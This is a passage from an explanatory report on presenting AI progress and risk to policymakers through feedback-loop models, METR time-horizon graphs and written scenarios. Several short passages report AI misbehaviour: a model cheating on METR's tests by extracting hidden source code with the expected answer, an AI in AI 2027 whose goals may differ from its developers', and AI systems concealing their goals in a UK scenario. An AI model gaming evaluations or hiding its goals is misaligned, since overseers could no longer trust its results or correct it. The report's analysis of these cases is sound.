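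The small diagrams in that first experiment contained no loops, and choosing a diet is easier than predicting what a loop will do. *How the Human Mind Thinks and Learns about Feedback Loops* suggests that loops are harder because people can hold only a limited number of links in mind at once and tend to see a sequence as a chain with a beginning and an end. A presenter can help by adding one arrow at a time and tracing the loop more than once. Pavlov and colleagues' instructor did this with the eight-variable loop, drawing a shorter arrow for each round of extra spending.

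### The AI pause model

The model by WillPetillo and colleagues is a useful example because the team explained how they built it and what they left undone. It has three layers. "Reality" contains the technical progress and market forces that drive AI development. These feed into "Perception", which covers the harms people experience now and those they expect. In "Response", activism, public concern and industry influence shape domestic and international regulation. Regulation then feeds back into "Reality" by limiting AI development.

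Four processes connect the layers:

| Process | How it works |
|---|---|
| Capability growth | Better AI improves research tools and attracts investment, which lead to better AI |
| Safety research | Better AI helps safety researchers, but more capable systems are also harder to control |
| Public reaction | Loss of control and costs to society cause public anger, which leads to regulation that limits AI |
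| Political struggle | Activists speed up the step from harm to regulation, and vested interests obstruct it |

The first process is reinforcing and the third is balancing. Safety research balances capability growth only if control improves faster than the need for it. The political struggle changes the strength of the public reaction and also contains a reinforcing loop. As the economy comes to depend on AI, companies have more money to lobby against a pause, and this lobbying allows the dependence to grow.

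The team measured everything on a scale from 0 to 1. For AI capability, 1 means full artificial general intelligence, at which point many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. The common scale makes it easy to connect things as different as anger and law. But a public anger of 0.4 has no unit, so no survey could show that it should have been 0.3. The scale also turns separate events into smooth quantities, so a disaster that changes a parliament's position overnight becomes part of a steady "incident rate". This is a serious loss in a model of politics, because WillPetillo and colleagues think a visible scandal could break the industry's hold on regulators.

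WillPetillo and colleagues designed the adjustable settings mainly for activist organisations and policymakers working on AI, who can enter their own beliefs and see what changes. Their main lesson is that there are many steps between a new AI capability and a new rule, and that each step delays and weakens the pressure for that rule. If five steps each pass on 80% of the pressure they receive, only about a third reaches the end (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They therefore think that a modest-looking transparency law could matter a great deal if it helps a government respond sooner to an accident. Political leaders could also make up for the losses by acting before public pressure forces them to.

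These are reasonable hypotheses, but the model doesn't yet test them. The team had not done a sensitivity analysis, which means rerunning a model with many different values to see whether its results hold. They call it the natural next step and say that limited time and tools prevented it. Without it, nobody can tell whether a quick response matters in the model because of the model's structure or because of a few numbers the team chose.

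As another check, the team reconsidered the logic when a simulation gave an implausible outcome. This catches mistakes, but it can also lead modellers to discard correct results that surprise them. People's intuitions about accumulation and compounding growth are poor, as the bathtub and savings experiments showed, so a correct model of a fast-growing system will sometimes look wrong. Modellers can guard against this by writing down what they expect before each run and recording the results they reject.

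### A model with two quantities

WillPetillo and colleagues also made a much smaller model of a growing capacity and something that limits it, such as AI development and regulation. They report that its behaviour depends on how fast the gap between the two produces new limits, compared with how fast capacity accelerates. The following equations are a reconstruction that fits the behaviour they describe:

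d*C*/d*t* = *a*(*C* − *L*)

d*L*/d*t* = *b*(*C* − *L*)

*C* is capacity, *L* is the limiter, and the left-hand sides are their rates of change. The gap *C* − *L* is the capacity that nothing yet restrains. Each year this gap adds to capacity at a rate *a* and to the limiter at a rate *b*. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap changes at the rate (*a* − *b*)(*C* − *L*). If *b* is smaller than *a*, the gap and capacity both grow exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays the same and capacity rises in a straight line. If *b* is larger, the gap shrinks towards zero and capacity levels off.

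Suppose that capacity starts at 1, the limiter starts at 0 and *a* is 0.5 a year. (This 1 is only a starting size and has nothing to do with the 0-to-1 scale of the large model.)

| Rate of response (*b*) | Other conditions | Capacity after 8 years | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 54.6 | Exponential growth |
| 0.25 | None | 13.8 | Slower exponential growth |
| 0.5 | None | 5.0 | Rises by 0.5 a year |
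| 1 | None | 2.0 | Levels off at 2 |
| 1 | Limiter starts 2 years late | 5.3 | Levels off at about 5.4 |
| 1 | About 5% of the limiter wears away each year | 2.4 | Grows by about 4% a year |

A causal loop diagram would have the same variables, arrows and signs for *b* = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Only the numbers distinguish a runaway process from one that stops. A graph of the first year would hardly help, because capacity after one year is 1.57, 1.50 and 1.39 respectively.

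The delay has a larger effect than it may seem to. Capacity grows to about 2.7 while the limiter is absent, then levels off at double that. A more forceful response would lower the final level, but never below 2.7, because the limiter in this model can stop growth but not reverse it. When the response starts on time, the final level is 1/(1 − *a*/*b*), the same formula as for loop gain with *a*/*b* in place of *f*. It is therefore just as sensitive near the threshold. Capacity levels off at 6 when *b* = 0.6, and at 11 when *b* = 0.55.

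The last row changes the conclusion. WillPetillo and colleagues found that other variables, such as the starting capacity, affect only the scale of the graph and not its shape. In the reconstruction, this is true only while the limiter is permanent. If the limiter wears away at all, because laws expire or inspectors lose their funding, capacity stays just far enough ahead of it to keep growing and never levels off. A minister who has learned from the first version that the response must outpace the growth would also need to know that someone has to keep renewing the response.

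Anyone can try such changes in a spreadsheet. One column holds the capacity and another the limiter, and each row adds a twelfth of the yearly change to the row above. With these monthly steps, the *b* = 0.25 case comes to 13.5 after eight years instead of 13.8. The main advantage of a small model is that a sceptical reader can check it this way and find its weak assumption in an afternoon, though the model can't show what *a* and *b* are for real AI development.

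### The objection to numbers

WillPetillo and colleagues report that when they had to make their assumptions exact enough to calculate with, they became uncomfortable with some they hadn't noticed before, and their list of things they knew they didn't know grew longer. This was their reply to critics of system dynamics, who have long complained that putting precise numbers on poorly understood things makes guesses look like settled knowledge. They see the explicit structure of causes as the main product and use the simulation mostly to check that structure for consistency.

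The reply is convincing about the people who build a model. To write an equation, they have to decide how much public concern it takes to produce regulation and how many months that takes, which the sentence "public concern leads to regulation" leaves open. But the objection is mainly about the people who see the finished graph. They didn't hear the team argue over whether a value should be 0.3 or 0.6, and a smooth line doesn't show that the value was disputed. Calling the output a consistency check doesn't help much when the team invites policymakers to change the settings and watch the output.

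So the objection stands for audiences until the modellers explain their doubts to them. A sensitivity analysis is the best way to do this, because it replaces one line with the range of results that the uncertain values allow. In the two-quantity model, a presenter could show all six rows of the table together and say that nobody knows which is closest to the truth. The exact numbers matter less if a conclusion holds in every run. If it doesn't, the presenter should say which value it depends on, or show only the diagram. Adjustable settings also show some of this uncertainty, but a user who changes one at a time can miss a combination that reverses the result.

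### Showing which loop dominates

A printed diagram also draws weak and strong loops with arrows of the same thickness. *LoopX* (Schoenberg, 2019) describes software that changes the drawing as a simulation runs. At each moment, the software calculates how much each variable contributes to a change in the next variable in the loop, multiplies these contributions around each loop, and compares the loops. A loop is dominant if it accounts for more than half of the change. An arrow's colour shows its sign, and its thickness shows its current strength.

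In the two-quantity model with *b* = 1, for example, the reinforcing loop at first adds 0.5 a year to capacity, and nothing limits growth. Two years later, the loop adds 0.82 a year and the limiter subtracts 0.63. An animation could show the limiter's arrow thickening until it almost matches the loop's, to explain why growth slows even though the reinforcing loop has become stronger.

The software can also simplify a large model by removing the parts that contribute least. Schoenberg's example is a 1968 model of a growing market. It has 48 variables and 23 loops, and the software can reduce it to four variables. Schoenberg warns that the result may oversimplify, that the software doesn't indicate how good a diagram is, and that one remaining arrow may stand for several paths of different importance. In a model of AI risk, the ranking of loops could also mislead, because the software bases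 it on what the loops do in a particular simulation. If the numbers in the model are guesses, the ranking is too. The diagram could omit public reaction to a major accident because no major accident happened in that run.

It remains unclear how much moving diagrams help people decide. In a pilot study, *The Effectiveness of Force Directed Graphs vs. Causal Loop Diagrams*, Schoenberg asked six people to manage the economy of an imaginary poor country. Two had a causal loop diagram and four had an interactive network that showed how each variable was changing. Before playing, neither person with the causal loop diagram could describe a workable strategy, while two of the four with the network came close. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, but a significant difference was unlikely with only six people. Most participants looked at the model only a few times and relied on a couple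 of graphs and trial and error.

### Drawing with the people affected

Martin and colleagues recommend community-based system dynamics, in which people who live with a problem help diagram its causes and learn to use the tools themselves. Their example is an American healthcare algorithm that chose patients for extra help, using past spending on care as a measure of need. Black patients had worse access to care, so they spent less than other patients who were equally ill, and the algorithm rated them as lower risk. The designers' causal reasoning left out the effect of access on spending, which Martin and colleagues think Black patients with experience of the system would probably have pointed out.

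That is plausible, but their paper argues for the method without measuring its effect. There is some evidence that working through a system's causes helps people understand it. Pavlov and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which students who discussed the causes at work in a business simulation performed better and understood the simulation better. The simulation had known rules, though, and a community drawing its own problem has no such rules to check its diagram against.

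A session to diagram an AI pause might include chip inspectors, safety testers at AI companies and the officials who draft regulations, because they are likely to know where the delays are. A group's diagram tends to grow, since everyone wants their own concern on it. The organisers can keep the full version as a record of what people said and draw a smaller one for each decision.

### Simplifying a published diagram

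*Seven Feedback Loops*, a paper posted on Futurium, the European Commission's discussion platform, shows what such cutting involves. It describes how companies that use AI to save money could set off an economic crisis, through loops in employment, banking, politics, dependence on foreign AI, education and inequality. The seventh "loop" is that AI advances faster than institutions adapt, which compares two speeds but describes no effect that feeds back on its cause.

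Suppose a labour minister has to decide whether to fund income support for people who lose their jobs to AI. Of the seven, only the first loop bears directly on the decision. The paper describes it with phrases such as "demand destruction" and "emergency cost-cutting", which already assume that things are getting worse. With neutral names and signs, it becomes:

> Use of AI to replace staff → (−) jobs → (+) household income → (+) consumer purchases → (+) company revenue → (−) pressure to cut costs → (+) use of AI to replace staff

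The loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. The banking loop would matter more to a central bank, and the other four can go in an appendix. The seventh item becomes a delay mark on the arrow from income support to household income, because the money takes time to arrive.

The minister also needs to see what could weaken the loop. If companies pass on their savings, AI may lower prices and allow people to buy more:

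> Use of AI to replace staff → (−) production costs → (+) prices → (−) consumer purchases

This path then rejoins the first loop, and the full circle has three minus signs, so it balances. The diagram now has eight variables besides income support, about as many as Pavlov's students could manage with help.

The diagram still needs evidence for each arrow. The paper calls the first loop "already active" because 40% of employers plan to reduce their workforce through automation. At most, that supports the arrow from AI to jobs. It doesn't show that lost wages reduce spending enough to cause further cuts. If every 100 jobs lost led to 30 more, those 30 to 9 more, and so on, the total would settle at about 143, which is serious but not a collapse. The paper also counts 77,999 jobs lost to AI in 2025 and gives a 10% chance of a "systemic cascade", but shows no calculation for that chance. The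 minister would learn more from a rough range for the number of further jobs lost per 100, since the case for acting early depends on that number.

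## Showing fast growth in graphs and numbers

Once officials accept that a feedback loop exists, they will want to know how fast it is moving. For AI, the usual evidence is a graph from METR, the organisation that measures time horizons. Each dot is an AI model, with its release date on the horizontal axis and its time horizon on the vertical axis, and the dots climb steeply. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the graph as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of the scientific evidence. The graph is also easy to misread, and MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

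### What the vertical axis measures

To find a model's time horizon, METR starts with people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then compared the times with how often AI models succeeded. Short tasks are usually easier for a model than long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success to near-certain failure as tasks get longer:

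*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time people need for the task, and *k* sets how steeply success falls. The time horizon is *h*. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half whatever the value of *k*, which is why METR calls this the 50% time horizon. For an imaginary model with a horizon of 4 hours and *k* = 1, the curve gives:

| Time people need | Model's chance of success |
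|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

METR would plot this model at a time horizon of 4 hours. METR's page with the current graph, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also gives 80% horizons, and this model's would be 1 hour.

An explainer could put another measure on the vertical axis, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. But a percentage stops at 100, so the line flattens as models approach that limit, even if they are still improving. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of the available measures can show whether AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. Either claim requires a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature, and Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. A test may show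 that one model is better than another without showing how much better.

The shape of the curve depends partly on the choice of axis. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the index rises steadily by 20 points, the time horizon grows 16-fold, so the same progress appears as a straight line on a graph of the index and a steep curve on a graph of the time horizon.

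Time horizons are still useful, because hours mean more to most people than index points and a government may care directly about the length of task that AI can do. But a doubling in the length of those tasks doesn't mean that AI has become twice as good. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) confused the two when it reported that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months.

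### Three common misreadings

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the task took humans, but people often take it to mean that the model can work unaided for four hours. The model might finish the same task in ten minutes, or run all night and fail.

Others wrongly assume that a model can reliably do any task shorter than its horizon. In the example above, it would still fail one in five of the one-hour tasks. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a sceptical essay by the psychologist Gary Marcus, distinguishes between two uses of a model with a 50% success rate. Such a model can be very valuable to a researcher who checks each result and discards the failures, but disastrous for a company that sends the results straight to customers.

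Such a company might want the 99% horizon. The formula gives about two and a half minutes for the imaginary model, but this figure is unreliable. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length. Nearly all of those tasks would have to be free of faults. If 2% were impossible to complete, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

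The most consequential misreading of the graph is that its software tasks represent all work. The Star points out that the graph does not measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is. AI performance can differ greatly even among computer tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives an older example in which people typically spent under two minutes on simple computer tasks and got about 73% right, while the best AI systems of the time got little more than 40%. Yet AI could already search texts that would take most people days to read.

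One reason for the difference is that computers can check some kinds of work automatically, which makes it easier to train AI on that work by trial and error. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on several measures has been faster since 2024, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Critics also doubt that the graph represents software work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and says METR timed too few people and drew them from its own network. Naam compares the benchmark with results from inside AI companies, and estimates that AI can handle real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. METR measured an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from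 early 2026.

These numbers come from different models and different ways of timing tasks. Naam notes that specialists may work up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR has in mind, which could explain much of the gap but not all of it. Averages from real work also hide large differences between tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR's figures are therefore best read as results on well-defined software tasks, and an explainer should include that phrase in the axis label.

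### Linear or logarithmic scale

On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal differences, so 1 and 2 hours are as far apart as 63 and 64. A logarithmic scale uses equal distances for equal multiples, so 1 and 2 hours are as far apart as 32 and 64.

Suppose a time horizon grows from 1 hour to 64 hours in two years, doubling every four months, on a graph 16 centimetres tall. With a linear scale that starts at zero, the line begins 2.5 millimetres from the bottom and reaches only 2 centimetres after a year. The last doubling takes up the top half of the graph. With a logarithmic scale that starts at 1 hour, every doubling takes up about 2.7 centimetres and the line is straight.

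A linear graph shows how large the recent increases are, but it flattens the early history and creates a bend that looks like a sudden change. On a graph drawn a year later, the bend appears in a different place. A logarithmic graph makes it easy to see whether growth has sped up or slowed down, because the slope changes, but it also makes explosive growth look gradual to anyone who overlooks the labels.

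The best evidence on whether people understand linear or logarithmic graphs better comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, and concerns infections and deaths rather than AI. In *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed Americans the same death figures on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. When asked to compare the deaths in two weeks, about 84% of those with the linear graph answered correctly, against about 41% of those with the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also made less accurate predictions. A likely reason is that a logarithmic line for total deaths flattens when the percentage growth slows, even if weekly deaths are still rising.

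Romano and colleagues found that the scale also changed people's worry and policy preferences. But Sevi, Aviña and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment in Canada and found that showing COVID-19 cases on a logarithmic rather than a linear scale did not affect citizens' support for confinement. The effect on understanding therefore seems more dependable than any effect on what people want governments to do.

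Romano and colleagues recommend a linear scale, or both scales together. For time horizons, using both is better. METR's dots run from a few seconds to many hours, so a linear graph hides nearly all of them along the bottom. The size of each increase also matters less than it did in the pandemic, because an extra hour of time horizon doesn't have a fixed importance the way an extra death does. A presenter could start with a linear graph of the last two years, then show the full history on a logarithmic one with familiar labels such as "1 minute", "1 hour" and "1 working day", and say aloud that each step up the side multiplies the time.

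### Growth rate or doubling time

A speaker can describe the same growth as a percentage, a yearly multiple or a doubling time. *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) tested whether the wording affects exponential growth bias. Participants considered a country with 974 cases of infection, growing by 26% a day, where protective measures could slow the growth to 9%. After 30 days there would be about a million cases without the measures and about 13,000 with them.

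Most participants who read the percentages drastically underestimated how many cases the measures would prevent. Participants did better when they read that cases would double every three days without the measures and every eight days with them. Asking about time instead of cases improved answers the most. Reaching a million cases takes about ten doublings, which is 30 days at the faster rate and 80 at the slower one. The median participant correctly answered that the measures would gain 50 days.

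An AI briefing could use the same wording. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow from 1 hour to 64 hours in 24 months. If they double every seven months, the same growth will take 42 months. The slower rate would give a legislature 18 more months to prepare, a figure that is easier to act on than a difference between two percentages. Researchers still need to test whether this wording improves people's judgements about AI.

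Yearly multiples are more common in writing about AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 figures, converts the old seven-month doubling time to growth of about 3.3 times a year and puts the newer pace at about 10 times a year, which means doubling about every three and a half months. The multiple makes a more dramatic headline, and readers may again take it to mean that AI is ten times as good.

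Doubling times can also mislead, because the same one-month cut has a larger effect when the doubling time is already short. Cutting it from 7 months to 6 raises yearly growth only from 3.3-fold to 4-fold, while cutting it from 4 months to 3 raises yearly growth from 8-fold to 16-fold. When comparing two trends, it therefore helps to say where each would lead by a particular date. It also helps to describe a measured trend as "has doubled every four months" rather than "doubles every four months", which sounds like a law of nature.

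### Showing uncertainty

METR's January 2026 table lists a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The model's horizon might have been anywhere from just under 3 hours to just over 12. Newspaper versions of the graph that show only the dots leave out this range.

The interval also excludes some uncertainty about the measurement. Before that table, METR had put the same model at 4 hours and 50 minutes, using a different set of tasks. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, quotes that earlier figure. In the January release, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models and reported that the new figures generally fell within the old intervals.

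The human times are also uncertain. METR averages the times of people who succeeded, and has to estimate times for tasks that nobody completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis under different assumptions. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

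The doubling time is steadier because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole line on a logarithmic graph without changing its slope. This partly answers Transformer's complaint about the people METR timed, because an unrepresentative group could make all the horizons wrong and still leave the trend about right. But if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, the error would vary with task length and could change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

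For some models, the result depends on what counts as success. In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. Two dots joined by a line, one for each way of scoring, would show this difference, which a single dot would hide.

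Some officials worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), using topics such as unemployment and migration. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when they expressed the uncertainty in words instead of as a numerical range. So "320 minutes, and plausibly anywhere from 170 to 729" is probably safer than "about five hours, although this is uncertain".

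### How far to extend the line

METR's January table gave three doubling times, depending on how much history the trend included. The doubling time was 196.5 days for the full series since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 88.6 days for models since 2024. To project one year ahead, multiply the starting horizon by 2 to the power 365/*D*, where *D* is the doubling time in days. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, this gives:

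| Doubling time | From 170 minutes | From 320 minutes | From 729 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 10 hours | 19 hours | 44 hours |
| 130.8 days | 20 hours | 37 hours | 84 hours |
| 88.6 days | 49 hours | 93 hours | 211 hours |

The forecasts in the middle column alone range from about half a working week to more than two. Including the uncertainty in the starting point widens the range to 10–211 hours, even though all the forecasts come from one table and look only one year ahead. A presenter who draws a single line has chosen one of these forecasts without telling the audience.

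The January graph could not show which trend was right. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks because, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long or longer. All three forecasts in the middle column are above 16 hours. Starting from 320 minutes, the fastest trend reaches 16 hours in about five months and the slowest in about ten. After that, the tasks are of little use for telling the trends apart. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but the interval of 8.5 to 55 hours is too wide for that one model to show which trend is right.

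People who follow the data closely disagree about how fast growth will be. *METR Time Horizons* expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizeable share of computing power. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, then wrote that forecasts made a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

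METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026, and they also say in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A longer time horizon on checkable tasks therefore would not show how well AI can do the rest of a researcher's job.

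It is also unclear what a model with a three-year horizon could do, even if the line did reach three years. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve working with other people.

A cautious graph would have a solid line only where METR has good measurements, and shading above 16 hours for the January tasks. It would show any forecast as three dashed lines, each labelled with the period it is based on. The dashed lines should stop after a year, because by then the fastest forecast is already nearly five times the slowest.

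The following caption would suit the January 2026 graph, drawn on a logarithmic scale with that shading:

> **How long are the software tasks that AI can do?** Each dot is an AI model. Its height shows how long skilled people need for tasks that the model gets right about half the time. It does not show how long the model can work alone, or how well it does other jobs. Each step up the side multiplies the task length by the same amount. Task length has doubled about every six and a half months since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. This trend may not continue. Results in the shaded area are unreliable because the test has too few tasks that long.

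## Writing scenarios

A written scenario can show what a company does with AI models, how a rival responds, and who has to decide whether to stop. A graph of time horizons leaves out these actions and decisions, though it can show that models manage longer tasks each year. Because a scenario puts events in order and names the people or organisations behind them, readers can follow a feedback loop through several turns and see where a delay causes somebody to act too late.

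Some scenarios are detailed forecasts of a single future. Others are written as a set, each describing a different future, and officials use them to check whether a plan would work in all of them. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a forum post, treats the two approaches as complementary, because comparing several futures can help people find the questions most worth forecasting.

### AI 2027, a detailed forecast

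The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to its *About Us* page, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. They drew on more than a dozen role-play exercises and on separate forecasts from the company FutureSearch, and hundreds of people reviewed the text. They also offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

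The story follows OpenBrain, an imaginary American company that trains AI models mainly to speed up its own research. In late 2025 it finishes Agent-1, which is good at many things but best at helping with AI research. OpenBrain uses each model to develop the next one faster. By the end of 2026, AI has made OpenBrain's software research 1.9 times as fast. By April 2027, the company has an AI that programs better than any person, and China has stolen a copy of one of its models. Later that year, Agent-4 makes research 50 times as fast, but nobody at OpenBrain is sure that it shares the company's goals.

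At 50 times the normal speed, OpenBrain does a year's worth of ordinary research in about a week. An oversight committee that met monthly would find that more than four years' worth had been done since its last meeting. A graph could show the speedup, but the story makes it easier to see why an ordinary delay has become dangerous.

OpenBrain's Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind. If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, it may lose control of it, and if it shuts Agent-4 down, DeepCent will take the lead. The race between the companies, one of the story's two loops, therefore discourages OpenBrain from interrupting the other loop, which is in its research. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on, and superintelligent AI, which far exceeds human abilities, eventually kills everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and regains control of its AI, but a small group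 of people ends up with enormous power.

### Who read it and how accurate it has been

Introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) write in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that millions of people read the scenario, including the American vice-president, JD Vance. They give no source for the number, but Vance told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read it. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's blog. Neither Vance's reading nor Kokotajlo's testimony shows that anyone understood the feedback loop or made a different decision because of it.

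*AI 2027* included many specific numbers and dates, which made it possible to check its predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the other predictions were on schedule. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project re-evaluated the scenario and put the pace at about 70–90%.

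The scenario's rapid rise from automated programming to superintelligence lasts from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those figures become about 32 and 51 months, which moves the rise to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before.

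The average depends on how they grouped the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so they averaged each category first to prevent that topic from dominating. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75%. An average also hides which parts of the story were right:

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | Outcome, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
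| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Lead over the nearest American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | No single figure graded here | Behind the predicted pace |

The last row matters most for the research loop and is also the hardest to measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo say it fell behind mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Strong revenue doesn't make up for that shortfall, because a company can earn a lot from AI that does little to improve its successor.

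Simply moving every event in the story to a later date would also be a mistake. In 2025, AI helped with research less than forecast, but the race between companies was closer. A weaker research loop and stronger competition could lead to different events, such as companies rushing to release models that are still fairly limited.

Public reaction is another weak point in forecasts of this kind. An AI Digest survey collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Epoch AI analysed the predictions in a post written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The median forecasts were close to the actual results on several technical tests. But respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. A scenario in which public anger soon slows AI down therefore needs a separate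 argument for that step.

### Sets of contrasting futures

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five versions of 2030. The scenarios differ on six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5: what AI can do, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it replaces and how far countries cooperate.

| Scenario | AI progress | Main features in 2030 |
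|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Limited use of AI, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Freely available models nearly match the best, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | People stay involved in most tasks, and many new jobs appear |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI replaces many office workers, and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | The United States and China race, and AI systems conceal their goals |

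Two of these futures, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. An official who assumed that slower progress would make AI safe could see from this comparison, but not from a single forecast, why it might not.

The Government Office for Science wants officials to test their policies against every scenario, asking "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" To make this possible, the scenarios deliberately leave out any new action by the British government. This removes a balancing loop, so Take-Off is not a forecast of what Britain would allow. The office also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is.

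This format is less useful for teaching how a feedback loop works. Each narrative goes through the six uncertainties in turn, so readers have to work out which event led to which. The summary of Take-Off mentions an arms race that pushes safety aside but doesn't describe the individual moves. A presenter could use these scenarios to choose a future, then write out the sequence of events that leads to it.

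*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, combines the two approaches. Its five scenarios range from a new slump in AI to an explosion of machine intelligence. The think tank says each scenario has a year-by-year story and several possible endings.

The team first listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI, then narrowed them down to nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One was whether AI could make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. Another was whether the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of its Chinese counterpart. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest.

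These decisions can hide important assumptions. For example, the Centre for Future Generations ruled out an escalating rivalry between the American and Chinese governments unless AI had first automated AI research. That rule alone removed 128 of the 512 combinations. But governments might race earlier for military or economic reasons, and a reader who sees only the finished stories wouldn't know that the team had excluded this possibility.

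The team also left out futures with powerful, freely available models that nobody misuses on a large scale, because it thought cases of misuse mattered more for policy. It didn't consider the omitted futures unlikely, so the share of bad futures in such a set isn't an estimate of their probability, and four bad futures out of five don't mean an 80% chance of a bad one.

There is little independent evidence that officials use these sets. The Government Office for Science says departments across government have used its first set, published in 2025, to test policies. In the trade press, Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) covers the launch of the new set. The Centre for Future Generations cited the first British set to support its own method. Better evidence would be a department's account of which scenario it used and how it changed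 a policy as a result.

### Why detail makes a story persuasive

Suppose a scenario needs five events to happen, each with an 80% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Events in a feedback loop usually aren't independent, because a model that is good at research makes a better successor more likely. Depending on how the events are linked, the chance of all five could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, but adding a sixth event can't make the scenario more likely.

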